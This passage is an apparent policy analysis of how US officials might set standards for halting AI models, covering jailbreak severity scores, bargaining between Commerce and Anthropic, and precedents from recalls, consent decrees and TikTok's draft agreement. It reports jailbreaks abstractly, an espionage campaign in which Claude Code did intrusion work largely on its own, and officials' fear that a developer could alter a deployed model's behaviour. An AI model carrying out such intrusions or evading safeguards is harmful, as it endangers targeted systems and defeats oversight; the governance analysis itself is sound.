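Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how urgently it responds to jailbreaks, but it does not propose a level at which the government should act. If any jailbreak were enough, the government could halt almost any model whenever it liked, because testers find jailbreaks in nearly every model. According to CNAS, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

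The US government already has a severity scale for cyberattacks that triggers action at a particular level. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews) describes its six levels, from an insignificant incident at zero to an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives at five. Under a 2016 presidential directive, incidents at level three or above generally count as significant, and federal agencies set up a joint group to coordinate the response. That scale rates an incident by its expected consequences. A jailbreak score is a weaker basis for drastic action because it depends on an estimate of what attackers might do with a technique they may never have used.

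*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar system that rates jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Broader industry support could make the scores more consistent. But an industry body cannot commit the Commerce Department to acting at a given level, or to leaving a model alone below it.

Who scores a jailbreak matters as much as the threshold. If Anthropic scores jailbreaks of its own models, it decides whether it has reached the threshold at which the state may shut it down. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors running their own vulnerability ratings. It would prefer an established security organisation such as OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. CNAS would give the job to the government's testers, CAISI and the National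 Security Agency, who would reproduce the jailbreak, try variations and test it on other companies' models before judging its severity.

CNAS proposes different axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality, unlocks and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. Depth describes whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange, through a longer conversation, or while the model works alone on a long task. Anthropic has no separate axis for this, although a model that stays jailbroken through a long task can do much more of an attacker's work.

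Government testers would have no commercial reason to give a jailbreak a low score, but they might have reason to give it a high one if their superiors had already decided to act. When a developer scores its own model, the rule that reviewers can only raise a level is useful because it stops the developer from lowering a bad score. If the government did the scoring, the same rule would let officials raise any jailbreak to the level at which they could intervene. A state that wanted the score to limit its own power would have to restrict and publish the reasons for raising it.

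Anthropic promises immediate mitigations only for the most severe jailbreaks, and the scale also has no timetable for the other levels. CNAS lists government responses in increasing order of severity, from patching the jailbreak to correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to verified users, and finally cutting off the public. It does not match these responses to particular ratings or set time limits for them.

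Under a completed rule, CAISI might score a reported jailbreak within three days, using a published list of comparison tools. At CJS-3, the developer would have a week to block the technique while the model stays online. At CJS-4, the Commerce Secretary could restrict access immediately, but would have to lift the restriction once a new test puts the level below 3. Someone would have to justify each figure, and a government might choose different figures when negotiating with one company than when writing a rule for everyone.

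Even then, the rule would cover only cyber misuse. Anthropic's scale does not rate a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon, or harm that a model causes on its own initiative. It also does not address the suspected Chinese access that officials raised in June. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* observes that Anthropic has an open, disclosure-friendly channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks but a locked-down programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The article attributes the difference to outside pressure after the shutdown rather than to the severity of the risks. A standard that grew out of one dispute could likewise have detailed rules for the harm that caused the dispute and none for harms that might be worse.

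### How California and the food regulator decide

Some public triggers apply to whole industries without using a score. California's regulations let its Department of Motor Vehicles suspend a company's permit to test driverless cars if the company's conduct makes testing "an unreasonable risk to the public". The department can do so immediately if safety requires it.

In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Three weeks earlier, a car with a human driver had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The department found that Cruise's vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. It alleged that Cruise had at first shown officials video that ended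 before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. The company could still test cars with a safety driver, and the department told it what it had to do to apply for reinstatement but didn't set a date.

On November 11, 2026, California took a more limited step against Waymo, barring its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo's cars continued to run on city streets. In its own published analyses, Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over comparable distances. If California could act only when a company's crash rate exceeded that of human drivers, it probably could not have barred Waymo from the freeways. The state's test was broad enough to let officials respond to one kind of dangerous behaviour in one setting.

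The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a broad trigger but must follow more procedure to use it. Since 2011 it has been able to order a recall if there is a reasonable probability that a food is adulterated or contains an undeclared major allergen, and that eating it is likely to cause "serious adverse health consequences or death". The law sets no percentage for "reasonable probability".

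The FDA must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the agency can order it to stop distribution, and must offer a hearing within two days. Only the head of the agency can then order the recall. The FDA issued its first such order in April 2018, to Triangle Pharmanaturals, which had not recalled products containing the herb kratom after tests found salmonella in some of them. Companies start most food recalls themselves, as they do with car recalls.

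The FDA also grades recalls by severity, from Class I to Class III. Its definition of Class I uses almost the same words as the health part of the test for a mandatory recall. An official who places a product in Class I has therefore already decided much of what an order requires, but the agency must still show that the food is adulterated or mislabelled and give the company its chance to act. A high jailbreak score could likewise be strong evidence for intervention but not enough on its own.

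### Choosing between a number and a broad test

A numerical trigger lets a developer estimate, before release, how close a model is to the threshold and decide whether to spend more on safeguards. It also makes unequal treatment easy to see.

These advantages depend on different reviewers reaching roughly the same score. The Amazon example shows how one contested judgement can change the result, and the choice of method can matter even more. In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which an attacker used Claude Code to try to infiltrate targets with little human help. The attacker used 30 of the techniques listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, which is about the same number as many medium-risk attackers use. Anthropic's own risk-scoring method gave the campaign the maximum score of 100. The technique count did not measure how much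 of the work the model did by itself.

The government's experience with CVSS is also discouraging. In 2019 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used CVSS scores to set deadlines for civilian federal agencies, giving them 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA has since dropped deadlines based on those scores. A CVSS severity score does not show whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, or whether an attack can be automated. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

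The same problem would affect jailbreak scores. Resilient Cyber contrasts a jailbroken customer-service chatbot with a jailbroken model that can operate a company's live systems unsupervised. The same technique could work on both and earn the same score, but the second model could do far more damage. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, says that safe tests cannot fully reproduce military systems or real crises. It therefore recommends that evaluators disclose the limits of a result instead of presenting a score as a complete measure of risk.

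CISA replaced its score-based deadlines with a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. An analyst answers a few questions, such as whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw and how much harm it could do, and the answers lead to a recommended action. The analyst still has to use judgement, but an outsider can see which answer led to the decision and challenge that answer. For a jailbreak, the questions could include whether government testers have reproduced it, whether it provides help that the comparison tools do not, whether attackers are using it, and whether the developer can block it within a few days.

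A broad test is better for harms that nobody anticipated, and for misconduct that a technical score would miss, such as hiding evidence from a regulator. But officials can stretch its wording. California and the FDA limit this with rules about how they use the power. The June order relied on a similarly broad phrase, "unacceptable risk", which came with almost no such rules.

The best arrangement for jailbreaks is probably a broad legal test with a published decision tree that uses a severity score as one input. Officials could still act within hours in an emergency, as long as they recorded which tools they had compared the model with and promptly gave the developer a chance to reply. Under such a rule, Commerce would have had to answer Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same work, even if it had still halted Fable 5.

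## How bargaining power shapes the terms

The developer and the government each decide what terms to accept for restoring a model by considering what would happen to them without a deal, an outcome economists call the disagreement point. A developer that loses a lot of money every day its model is offline will accept strict terms, and officials who lose little by waiting can turn down lenient ones. If the two sides negotiate an intervention standard during a shutdown, the threshold they agree on will depend partly on how dangerous the model is and partly on who could hold out longer.

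### A model of bargaining under threat

The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli worked out the logic for pollution in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In their model, a regulator asks a firm to cut its emissions by agreement, while the legislature has a probability *p* of passing a law that forces a cut.

The firm compares the cost of the agreed cut, *V*, with the cost of complying with the law, *L*. It accepts if

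*V* ≤ *p* × *L*

The right-hand side is what the firm expects to pay if it refuses. The regulator cares about the public benefit of the agreed cut, *B*, minus its cost. If the law would bring a net benefit of *N*, the regulator accepts if

*B* − *V* ≥ *p* × *N*

The firm's condition sets the largest cut they could agree on and the regulator's sets the smallest. (This version leaves out administrative costs.)

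Suppose the law would require the firm to cut 100 tonnes at $1.25 million a tonne, for a total of $125 million. Under an agreement, the firm could choose its own methods and pay only $1 million a tonne. Each tonne cut is worth $3 million to the public. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, refusing an agreement would cost the firm $62.5 million on average, so it will agree to cut up to 62.5 tonnes. The regulator expects a net benefit of $87.5 million from waiting for the law. An agreement yields a net benefit of $2 million a tonne, so the regulator needs a cut of at least 43.75 tonnes.

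| Chance of a law | Smallest cut the regulator accepts (tonnes) | Largest cut the firm accepts (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.5 | 25 |
| 50% | 43.75 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 78.75 | 112.5 |

A stronger threat raises both limits. At 90%, the firm would agree to cut more than the law demands, because it saves so much by choosing its own methods. At 20%, the toughest possible agreement achieves a quarter of what the law would.

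Bargaining power determines where in the range the two sides settle. At a 50% chance of a law, a regulator that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets 62.5 tonnes, while a firm that can make one has to give only 43.75. Segerson and Miceli conclude that such agreements can be good or bad for the environment, depending on how strong the threat of a law is and who has the bargaining power.

The range exists because an agreed cut costs less per tonne than a legislated one. If the agreed cut also cost $1.25 million a tonne, both limits at 50% would be 50 tonnes, leaving nothing to bargain over.

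### What a shutdown is worth in a negotiation

In the pollution model, the threatened law would itself do some good. A halting order costs the developer the same amount whether it is justified or mistaken.

Suppose a developer loses $20 million for each day of a shutdown. Without a deal, the shutdown would last 60 more days and cost $1.2 billion. The developer therefore gains from any terms that cost it less than $1.2 billion, counting repairs, staff, computing power and customers lost to stricter safeguards. If a court could end the shutdown in 10 days, refusing a deal would cost only $200 million, and the developer would gain only from terms that cost it less than that. Officials could get concessions that cost the developer $500 million in the first case but not in the second, although the model is equally dangerous in both.

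No developer can be sure of winning in court. If it has a 50% chance of a court ending the order on day 10, and the shutdown otherwise runs its full length, it should expect 35 days offline and be willing to pay up to $700 million to avoid them. With a 10% chance, it should be willing to pay up to $1.1 billion. Courts can review export orders only on very narrow grounds, so the limit for a developer facing one is probably closer to $1.1 billion.

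The prospect of court review can therefore change a deal even if nobody sues. It also makes the government's leverage depend on its evidence. If judges look closely at the reasons for an order to halt a model, a well-founded order will survive and officials will keep their $1.2 billion of leverage, while a baseless one will lose most of its force. Without that scrutiny, both orders are equally useful in a negotiation, so officials have less reason to test a model before halting it.

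The review also has to be fast. On March 9, 2026, Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the Pentagon, in California and in Washington. The California court blocked the Pentagon's measures after 17 days, while the Washington court ruled against the company after 200 days. Commerce lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days of negotiation, so even a ruling as fast as California's would have come only one day earlier. In the hypothetical case, a ruling after 17 days would put the ceiling at $340 million, and one after 200 days would not lower it.

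### The Pentagon's leverage

Those lawsuits arose from an earlier negotiation, which shows how much pressure a government can put on a developer without export controls. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiation in detail. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

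On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its models without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin pointed out that the first threat would have treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

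Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. He formally designated it on March 3. The next morning Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had called Anthropic hostile in a memo, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract language.

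A government that buys little from a developer can still put pressure on it by threatening its sales to other customers. The Pentagon contract was a small part of the pressure on Anthropic, which feared that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the contract's full value. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it.

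The two courts reached opposite results under different statutes. Besides finding retaliation for speech, Lin held in August that Anthropic did not fit the first statute, a procurement law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas's opinion that this law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In his view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its opinions on AI.

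Katsas's reading gives the government more bargaining power because it lets officials treat a supplier's refusal of a term as a security risk. Judge Henderson objected in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. The Pentagon's supporters reply that the military cannot base its plans on a supplier that may object to lawful operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. The uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to penalise a company's other business.

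In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The judges described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and were reluctant to manage military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This reasoning would be a problem for any developer seeking quick relief from a national security order. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court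 to grant it because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A threat gives a developer reason to agree only to the extent that agreeing removes it. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. In the order, Lin took this as a concession that the company could not have escaped the measures by accepting the Pentagon's terms. In the shutdown example, if officials were as likely as not to reimpose the shutdown order straight after a deal, the deal would save the developer only $600 million on average, and the developer should offer correspondingly less. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the June controls, which may have reduced what Anthropic was willing to promise.

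The published restoration terms do not mention autonomous weapons or surveillance, which fits Sacks's denial of any link between the two disputes. But on June 3, nine days before Lutnick's letter, Hegseth had refused to reconsider the second designation. Anthropic was therefore negotiating with Commerce while Hegseth's department was trying to drive it out of defence work.

### Anthropic's leverage

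The government also needed Anthropic. Its defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove it. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying it, and Amodei discussed further collaboration with White House officials. Judge Lin noted that the government offered no evidence explaining why it would work this closely with a company it considered an intolerable risk. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) described the two positions as awkward to reconcile.

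The government's dependence on Anthropic had limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Anthropic's position was stronger in cyber defence, where it had a model that the government could not easily replace. That may also help explain why Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5. Anthropic will lose some of this leverage as rivals catch up.

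An AI developer may have a lasting bargaining advantage because it knows its own models better than the government does. Segerson and Miceli's conditions are easy to apply if both sides know what a cut costs, but if only the firm knows, it can exaggerate the cost. In the example with a 50% chance of a law, a firm that persuaded the regulator that each tonne cost $1.2 million instead of $1 million could claim that it would accept a cut of at most 52 tonnes, when its real limit was 62.5. The developer could similarly overstate how many harmless requests a stricter classifier would block. Government testers can measure this themselves if they have the staff and access.

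Ignorance can also make officials too harsh. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In Lin's court, the government backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and it did not dispute that the company cannot reach a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. Katsas answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. He was right that the problem returns with every release. Even officials who know how one model behaves must test the next, and they depend on its developer for much of what they know about it.

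A developer facing a divided government can look for the official most willing to settle. During the shutdown, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported a clash between the national cyber director and the Treasury secretary over the response to AI. Washington was also losing some of the people who could negotiate such standards. The same report said that the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan and the cyber director's head of policy both planned to leave.

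### Coercion and capture

A government coerces a firm when it uses a threat to obtain things that it could not lawfully demand or that have little to do with the danger. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warned of this a month before the shutdown. He argued that if officials can block a release, they may start by asking for guardrails against cyberattacks and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. He cited China, where regulators turned a registration scheme for AI services into a licensing system that also checks their ideology. American courts are more independent than Chinese ones, and the constitutional ban on retaliation for speech gives firms some protection. But a developer must survive until a court rules and prove that retaliation motivated an order that officials can justify on security grounds.

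The concessions provide some evidence of whether bargaining power shaped the terms. Blocking the technique in Amazon's report and giving government testers access to the new safeguards were both obviously connected to the June order. Anthropic's promise of staff and computing power for shared government priorities is harder to explain as a fix for the problem behind that order, though it may be harmless, especially if it only continues existing work. A judge or legislator worried about coercion could ask officials to explain how each concession reduces the risk that led to the shutdown.

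Capture is the opposite danger, in which an agency comes to serve the firm it regulates. Even without bribery, officials may come to rely on the developer's engineers for explanations and on its computers for their tests. They may also be slow to admit that the safeguards have failed after announcing a successful deal. If the developer helps to write the standard, it can favour methods it already uses and put its rivals at a disadvantage.

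In September, Lutnick said that his government trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick*). The same week, he introduced Anthropic's Tom Brown to a meeting of G20 ministers, where Brown praised a post by Trump about data centres. Companies often flatter governments, so this does not establish that Commerce coerced Anthropic or was captured by it. But Lutnick described the trust as earned by compliance, and a standard based on trust would be hard for another developer to meet or for an outsider to check.

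Coercion and capture can also occur together. Officials might get favours while the developer gets a lenient safety test. Both would prefer this to no deal, and the public would bear the risk. In *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, Hansen (1997) found that agreements between regulators and polluters could even raise compliance costs and leave society worse off, and he suggested an effective legislative veto as a check. For AI, Congress could require Commerce to submit any negotiated intervention standard to it before the standard takes effect, while still letting officials make temporary repairs in an emergency.

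### What a deal with one firm can do better

Dealing with a single firm has advantages. Commerce and Anthropic settled in 18 days, less time than agencies usually allow for public comments on a proposed rule. They could also fit the repair to one technique and one company's safeguards, whereas a general rule would have had to suit developers whose safeguards work differently. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) describes this flexibility as one of the main attractions of an agreement, because it lowers the cost of compliance.

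The officials could learn from the negotiation as well. Government specialists spent two weeks talking with Anthropic's engineers about how a frontier model's safeguards fail and what repairing them involves. If officials had tried to write a permanent rule on June 12, they would have known much less about what to put in it.

### Two earlier experiments

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to obtain these benefits with Project XL, which it launched in 1995. A company could propose its own rules for a site if it promised better environmental results than the ordinary rules would produce. Intel, for instance, accepted a limit on total air emissions from a chip plant in Arizona, and in return could change its manufacturing processes without seeking a new permit each time.

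*The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations* surveyed 11 projects in 1999 and found that setting up a tailored agreement cost each firm over $450,000 on average. Most of the cost came from dealing with the EPA, not from the long talks with local residents and environmental groups that many people blamed. Broader and more complex proposals cost more, so the programme discouraged the innovative proposals from which the EPA could have learned most. It also favoured large firms, which could more easily afford to take part.

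For a frontier developer, $450,000 is trivial. The hypothetical firm losing $20 million a day would lose that much in about half an hour. Officials' time is scarcer. Specialists from several agencies worked on Anthropic's models in June, and they could not easily have done the same for five developers at once. In Project XL, the EPA also set no firm baselines or limits for proposals at the outset, so each company could bargain over what counted as better performance, a problem that money would not have solved. Commerce and Anthropic likewise had no published standard for an adequate repair.

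The bank rescues of 2008 are a better comparison for speed. In March, the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns over a single weekend. In September, officials let Lehman Brothers collapse, and a day later the Fed rescued the insurer AIG with a loan of up to $85 billion in exchange for almost 80% of the company. The law professors Steven Davidoff and David Zaring (2008) wrote that these apparently haphazard choices made more sense as a series of deals by officials who came from investment banking.

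In *Regulation by Deal* (2009), Davidoff and Zaring argue that dealmakers use contracts to get around some legal constraints and care more about closing the current deal than about treating firms consistently. According to the abstract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Davidoff & Zaring on the government's response to the financial crisis*, officials "pushed the limits" of their legal authority as they made one deal after another. Davidoff and Zaring still think the law gave the deals a structure. The Volokh blogger disagrees and sees officials exploiting gaps where the law hardly constrained them.

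The comparison with AI is imperfect. The banks needed public money to survive, whereas Anthropic needed the government to lift its own order. A banking panic can also spread within hours, and nobody has shown that the Fable jailbreak was as urgent. In October 2008 Congress gave the Treasury $700 billion and wide discretion over how to spend it, and the Treasury used much of the money to make more deals. Even so, an AI statute that let officials halt models without specifying a trigger could lead to more deals in the same way.

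## Consent decrees and other enforceable agreements with one firm

Commerce and Anthropic recorded the terms for restoring Claude Fable 5 in a letter and a blog post that differ on what the company must do. The US government can record a deal with one firm more formally, as a consent decree entered by a court, a consent order issued by an agency, or a mitigation agreement signed by security officials. Each lets the government punish a firm that breaks its promises. An intervention standard must also restrain the government, which these agreements rarely do.

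### How a consent decree works

A consent decree usually goes through six steps:

1. The government investigates a firm and drafts a complaint naming the law it believes the firm broke.
2. The two sides negotiate what the firm must do. The firm usually admits nothing.
3. The government files the complaint and the proposed decree in court, often on the same day.
4. A judge reviews the decree and enters it as a court order.
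5. The firm carries out the terms and reports on its progress, sometimes to an outside monitor.
6. If the firm breaks a term, the government asks the judge to hold it in contempt. The judge can then fine the firm until it obeys.

In a small 2015 case, the government accused the investor Len Blavatnik of failing to report a share purchase to the antitrust authorities, and he agreed to pay $656,000 under a consent decree. The Justice Department explained that the decree would not count as an admission, and that the court would keep the power to interpret, change and enforce it. The government could withdraw its consent until the judge entered the decree.

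Contempt proceedings are quicker than a new lawsuit because the government has to prove only that the firm disobeyed the decree, not that it broke the original law. But the term the firm disobeyed must be clear. A judge could punish a developer for missing a seven-day deadline to block a jailbreak, whereas Lutnick's condition that Anthropic deal with security risks proactively would be much harder to enforce.

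### Public review under the Tunney Act

Congress passed the Tunney Act in 1974, after the Nixon administration had settled antitrust cases against the conglomerate ITT amid suspicions of political favours. The act added a public review stage between the filing and approval of antitrust consent decrees.

Under the U.S. Code (2009), the Justice Department must file the proposed decree with the court and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 60 days before it takes effect. The department also publishes a statement explaining the alleged violation, the remedy and the alternatives it considered. Anyone may comment, and the department must respond. The judge must then find that the decree is in the public interest, after considering factors listed in the Code, such as the decree's effect on competition and whether it ends the alleged violations.

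The bill that Congress (1973) debated also required each defendant to file a record of its lobbying over the settlement, except for contacts by its lawyers in the case. Under a similar requirement, the public would have learned a good deal about the direct dealings that Anthropic's executives and engineers had with officials from several agencies in June 2026.

Judges have generally deferred to the government. *Mocking the Public Interest* (2012) cites a 1975 case in which the court noted that it was "not settling the case" and asked only whether the settlement was "within the reaches of the public interest". Some later courts would reject a decree only if approving it made a mockery of the judicial function. Congress rejected that standard in *Public Law 108-237* (2004), but the argument over how closely judges should review decrees has continued. In September 2026 the American Antitrust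 Institute, a non-profit, devoted its comment on the government's case against the concert company Live Nation to the standard of review. Most decrees attract no comments, according to course notes by the Georgetown law professor Dale Collins.

The Tunney Act covers only antitrust cases. In a brief published by the FTC (2015), the government argues that the Act does not apply to settlements that merely impose a penalty, because such settlements have little effect on third parties. By the same reasoning, a decree about when the state may switch off a widely used AI model would deserve public comment, since it would affect millions of people who had no part in the negotiations.

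The 60-day public comment period alone is more than three times as long as Fable 5 was under export controls, so a developer and the government would need interim terms to get a model back online. They could then ask a court to approve a permanent version.

### The two Facebook orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can settle a case without a judge. It publishes its complaint and an order the firm has agreed to, takes comments (usually for 30 days), and then votes on whether to make the order final. If the firm breaks the order, the government has to go to court to seek civil penalties. The commission can reopen an order and set it aside, as it did with the AI writing service Rytr.

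Facebook accepted its first order in 2012, after the FTC charged it with deceiving users about privacy. In 2019 the government sued the company for breaking that order. The FTC alleged that Facebook had misrepresented both how far users could control their data and what it made available to third parties, and had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. The government also accused Facebook of a new deception over phone numbers that users had supplied for a security feature. The company settled for $5 billion and a much stricter order.

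| | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged violation | Deception about privacy | Breaches of the 2012 order, and deception about phone numbers |
| Penalty | None | $5 billion |
| Main duties | Honest privacy claims and a privacy programme | A board privacy committee, and a privacy review before every new or changed product |
| Outside assessor | Assessment every two years | Assessment every two years and quarterly reports to the board's privacy committee, without relying mainly on management's word |
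| Duration | 20 years | 20 years |

Under the 2020 order, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, must certify every quarter that the company complies with the privacy programme, and he risks civil and criminal penalties if he certifies falsely, according to the FTC (2019). Only the board's privacy committee, not Zuckerberg, can remove the compliance officers. Shareholders can dismiss members of that committee only for cause and with the votes of two-thirds of the shares, according to JD Supra. The FTC can approve or remove the outside assessor, and can use the same tools for obtaining evidence as a party to a lawsuit.

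The settlement needed a judge's approval because it included a penalty for breaking an earlier order. The FTC could not amend its 2012 order until the court entered the settlement on April 23, 2020, nine months after the commission announced it (FTC, 2020).

Two features of this history matter for AI. Facebook had an outside assessor throughout the years in which the government says it was breaking the first order, so appointing a monitor does not guarantee that violations will be caught. Even the second order, one of the most detailed the FTC has obtained, contains no rule on when the government may take Facebook offline. Under that order, Facebook reviews its own products before launch, and almost all the duties are Facebook's obligations to the commission.

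### Agreements without a violation or a judge

A government can negotiate a mitigation agreement without alleging a violation. The usual American version comes from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agency heads that reviews foreign investments for security risks. Debevoise's *National Security Update* (2024), a law firm bulletin, describes these agreements as legally binding arrangements to reduce the risks of foreign ownership. A firm signs because the President could otherwise block the investment or order the investor to sell. No judge approves the agreement, the committee keeps it confidential, and the government can fine a firm that breaks it.

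The June 2026 terms resemble a CFIUS mitigation agreement. Commerce did not publicly accuse Anthropic of breaking a law. The company promised security measures, and Lutnick agreed to stop using a power against it as long as it kept its promises. But CFIUS has authority only over certain transactions involving foreigners, and no statute creates a similar system of contracts for deployed AI models.

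### TikTok's draft agreement

The closest precedent is an unsigned mitigation agreement between the US government and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. ByteDance acquired the video app Musical.ly in 2017 and relaunched TikTok in the United States the next year. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets behind TikTok's American service. ByteDance challenged the order in court, and in February 2021 the judges paused the case so the two sides could negotiate.

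The D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024) recounts at least 14 meetings or calls, nine presentations by TikTok and 15 email exchanges. TikTok submitted its last draft agreement in August 2022. Under that draft, a new subsidiary would have guarded American users' data and run the sensitive parts of the service, and its managers would have needed government approval. Oracle, an American software company, would have stored the data and inspected TikTok's source code.

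The draft also contained a power to shut TikTok down in the United States, which the parties called a "temporary stop". The text, reprinted in the Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), lists 12 events. Within three days of any one of them, TikTok had to cut off its American users. The events included these:

- Oracle reported that TikTok had released code that Oracle had not inspected.
- Oracle reported that ByteDance had denied it access to the source code.
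- An audit indicated that ByteDance had kept American users' data after the deletion date, on purpose or through gross negligence.
- The companies failed to remove someone from a post after the government had told them to in writing.

If TikTok did not comply, the agencies monitoring the agreement could have Oracle cut off access instead.

This was a far more complete intervention standard than anything published about Fable 5. TikTok's managers could have read the triggers in advance. The evidence would usually have been a notice from Oracle or the result of an audit. For three of the triggers, the agencies could decide in writing that a stop was unnecessary. The measure had a deadline, and its reach was limited because TikTok could keep serving users in other countries.

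The draft's provisions for restoration were much weaker. TikTok could return only with the agencies' written consent, and they would decide "in their sole discretion" and with no deadline whether it had fixed the problem. The draft protected the company better on smaller matters. For instance, if the agencies did not object within 30 days to its policy for choosing suppliers, the policy counted as accepted.

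Ama Adams, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray (2023), called the inspection rights and the outside monitor fairly typical of such agreements, but said she had never seen one go so far in setting up a structure with allegiance to the United States. Tubefilter's *A leaked draft of TikTok’s U.S. government agreement shows unprecedented federal oversight* (2023) relays a Forbes report that TikTok wanted written checks on the U.S. government's power and protection against sudden changes to the agreement.

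### Why the government rejected the draft

TikTok's lawyers said the committee stopped substantive negotiations, Fortune (2024) reported. In court, the government said it rejected the draft because some American data would still have gone to China and ByteDance's executives would still have had influence over the American service. The government also doubted that Oracle could review the code well enough and that it had the means to monitor compliance itself, so it would have had to trust ByteDance, which it did not.

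They also objected to the shutdown clause. A senior official wrote that it would not give the government "anything resembling complete discretion" to close TikTok on its own assessment of the risk. TikTok's expert called it a unilateral remedy on a scale unmatched in any such agreement. Both descriptions were accurate, because the clause was severe but applied only to failures to carry out the agreement. It would not have applied if American intelligence had discovered a danger that involved no such failure.

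The official's objection therefore counts against any intervention standard, because a standard that limits the state denies it complete discretion. The objection was more reasonable in TikTok's case than it sounds, because a shutdown clause based on breaches is useful only if officials can detect them, and they thought ByteDance could hide them. With a hosted AI model, government testers can at least try a reported jailbreak themselves.

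Congress passed a law in April 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose the American services that kept the app running. The law named both companies and set up a general procedure for other apps controlled by foreign adversaries.

### What the courts made of it

TikTok argued that its draft agreement was a milder way to protect national security, so the Constitution's guarantee of free speech ruled out the harsher one. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in December 2024. The judges considered it a question of judgement, not fact, whether Oracle's review or the shutdown clause would have been enough, and they would not override officials who had spent more than two years trying to reach an agreement.

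In the court's view, the shutdown clause would also raise free-speech questions, because officials who oversaw a large communications platform and could shut it down would become involved in its daily operations. An AI decree could raise the same questions to the extent that courts treat a model's answers as protected speech.

The judges did not object to a law that singled out one company, as long as doing so served an appropriate government interest. They noted that naming TikTok let Congress deal with the immediate threat quickly, while the general procedure covered later cases.

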